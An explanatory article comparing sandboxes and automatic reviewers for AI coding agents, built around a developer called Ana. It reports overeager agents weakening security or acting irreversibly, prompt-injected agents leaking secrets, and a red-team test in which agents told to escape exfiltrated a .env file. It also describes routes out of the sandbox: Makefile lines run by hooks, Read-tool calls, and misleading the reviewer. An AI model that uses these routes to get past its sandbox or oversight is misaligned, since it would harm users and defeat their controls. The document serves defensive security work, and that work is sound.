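OpenAI tested the reviewer's accuracy mostly on invented cases, because its staff's real work contains few dangerous requests. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection and involved running an attacker's code, exposing secrets or uploading data. That rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses weren't serious, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

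A miss rate near 10% would be alarming in a kernel check, which has to hold against an attacker who keeps trying. It makes more sense to compare the reviewer with a tired user, but OpenAI didn't test human reviewers on the same cases, so the published results can't show which is better. Attackers can also target the reviewer, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Actions a command takes inside the sandbox, such as adding a harmful line to the `Makefile`, don't go through the reviewer.

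Cursor's recommended mode, also called Auto-review, runs commands directly if the user has allowed them, sandboxes other shell commands where it can, and sends the rest to a language model on Cursor's servers. Cursor's documentation warns that this model isn't a security boundary, according to Cornelißen.

### Parts of an agent that run outside

A sandbox around commands may not cover the agent's other tools. OpenAI's Codex applies its limits to its built-in file operations as well as to the programs it starts, while Claude Code sandboxes only shell commands. If Ana hides `.env` with the `denyRead` setting, a test can't open the file, but Claude Code's Read tool, which has separate permission rules, still can. A hostile test can't call Read directly, so it would have to print text that leads the model to call it.

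Hooks are a greater danger. In Claude Code, a hook can be a command that runs automatically at certain points, such as after an edit, with the user's full access. Suppose Ana has a hook that runs `make format` whenever the agent changes a file. A confined test could add a line to the `Makefile`, and the hook would run it outside the sandbox after the next edit, without Ana or the model having to approve anything.

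In Claude Code, local Model Context Protocol servers and the language servers that check code for errors also run with full access. Copilot runs both inside its sandbox by default. Codex users can confine such a server themselves, and Bolin gives an example using the `codex sandbox` command. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's optional extensions, called mods, run inside the agent itself, so the sandbox doesn't restrict their file access or network requests either.

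Ana can avoid tracking these exceptions by confining the whole agent, as nono does. But the limits then have to allow everything the agent itself needs, including a connection to its model, and every command it starts gets the same access. The limits also last for the life of the process, so Ana can't relax them halfway through a task. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes a newer feature that partly addresses this problem by giving each tool call its own, narrower permissions.

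### TNG's test of four sandboxes

In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reported a test of how well a sandbox contains an agent that is trying to escape, which published defaults don't show. The testers built a fake application with a `.env` file full of keys and put a directory of fake secrets outside it. They then told agents running Claude Opus and Sonnet to escape, with permission prompts turned off so that only the sandbox could stop them. The attacks fell into six categories: reading `.env`, reading outside the project, writing or deleting outside it, reaching the internet, sending data out and running dangerous shell commands.

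None of the four sandboxes blocked everything:

- **Claude Code's own sandbox**, on macOS, held up well against writes and attempts to gain privileges. It didn't stop reads or network use, and the agent sent the whole `.env` file to an outside server.
- **nono** couldn't hide `.env` inside a permitted directory on Linux, and the testers had to configure it carefully to restrict the network.
- **OMAC**, TNG's own wrapper, puts the whole agent under Seatbelt or Landlock and asks the user about each new file or host. It blocked `.env` and access outside the project, and sent network traffic through a proxy.
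- **TNG's container** hid `.env` and protected the host's files and network. The agent ran as root inside it and deleted the container's file system, but the host was unharmed.

nono's failure on Linux follows from Landlock's design, which can't make an exception inside a directory that a rule has opened. The result for Claude Code is more surprising, because its proxy is supposed to start with no permitted domains. The likeliest explanation is the missing prompts. In Claude Code, the permission mode decides what happens when a command tries to reach an unlisted host, and a mode that bypasses permissions may simply let it through. This mode also allows retries outside the sandbox, but those would have let the agent write outside the project too, and it didn't.

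The test is therefore good evidence about Claude Code with its prompts off, but weaker evidence about an ordinary session. TNG made two of the four products and doesn't report how many times it tried each attack, so the results don't support a ranking. They do show that a sandbox's settings matter as much as its mechanism. For example, Claude Code could have hidden `.env` with a `denyRead` rule and a matching rule for its Read tool.

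### The case for a separate machine

Ana could give the agent its own system instead of restricting processes on hers. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), published by Kudelski Security in November, compares nono with three products for sandboxing an agent: Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. The first two use small virtual machines, while OpenShell enforces a policy on what the agent may do.

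An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so it is closer to Codex's sandbox than to a virtual machine. Red Hat (2026) points to a kernel flaw disclosed that year that any unprivileged process could exploit reliably. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the host.

A private kernel also has a practical benefit. Sekaran and Selajev write in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* that each sandbox has its own Docker service. Tests that start containers can use that service, so Ana doesn't have to expose the one on her laptop.

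In July, Daniel Vaughan (2026) summarised measurements of how much these products reveal about the host. Code inside E2B and Microsandbox, which use virtual machines, could find no identifying details. Code inside gVisor, which runs a substitute kernel as an ordinary program between the sandbox and the host, found two. Code inside Daytona, which uses containers, found ten, including the kernel version, which could help an attacker choose an exploit.

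The same summary counts system calls, but those numbers are harder to interpret. Ordinary containers exposed 57 to 62 calls to the host kernel, while gVisor's filter allows 84. The higher count doesn't make gVisor weaker, because the filter restricts gVisor itself, and hostile code has to get past gVisor before it can use those calls.

Willison (2026) argues in *External sandboxes for coding agents* that people who must approve every action start approving without thinking, and that automatic reviewers depend on a model judging each action correctly. A sandbox doesn't depend on such judgement, which Willison argues matters more with small, cheap models because they make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection.

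Willison released three prototypes in November 2026. In each, Claude Code, Codex or another agent called Pi runs on the user's Mac as usual but sends its commands to a Linux virtual machine. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user has mounted, and it has no network access unless the user turns on a proxy. SSH keys are inaccessible by default, whereas Codex users ordinarily have to write a profile to hide them. Willison kept the agent outside the virtual machine so that it can't alter itself or its surroundings and the boundary is easier to audit.

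A virtual machine doesn't protect what the user puts inside it. If an agent in the virtual machine has a publishing token and a network connection, it can leak the token as easily as it could from the user's laptop. Red Hat therefore argues that no single sandbox technology deals with both kernel exploits and hijacked agents. Red Hat (2026) tested a combination of two by running the agent OpenCode under OpenShell's policy inside a small virtual machine.

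The project folder is another weak point. Willison's simplest example mounts the whole folder as writable, so a hostile test could add a Git hook in `.git` unless the tool makes an exception for that directory. Codex's default sandbox prevents this. Ana could mount `.git` read-only, but she would have to set that up herself even with the stronger boundary.

### The case for staying on the user's system

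OpenAI considered running Codex in a disposable virtual machine on Windows. Wiesen says this offered stronger security, but Codex has to work on the user's actual files with the user's own tools, and a separate machine would need to be set up and connected to the real one. Windows Home also lacks Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine.

Willison's first prototype emulates a 32-bit PC running Alpine Linux, so the Mac compiler and libraries that Ana normally uses don't run there. She would have to install Linux versions, and her tests would no longer check the program she builds on her Mac. Emulation would probably also make a large build much slower. His other two prototypes use Apple's container software and the virtual machine program QEMU.

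Starting a virtual machine is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Pillar Security reports startup times of about 150 milliseconds for E2B and about 90 for a Daytona container. Seccomp and Landlock add only a few microseconds, but the longer startup is hardly noticeable in a test run that takes a minute. Keeping a second set of tools up to date is a bigger burden.

Confining an agent on the user's own system also takes some setup. On Linux, Claude Code needs two extra packages, and some versions of Ubuntu need a change to AppArmor. A developer writing on fingon.iki.fi keeps Go's build caches outside the project. The default sandboxes of Codex and Claude Code interfered with using them there, and the developer eventually moved every agent to nono. A virtual machine would have needed a similar adjustment, since it can access only the folders that its user mounts.
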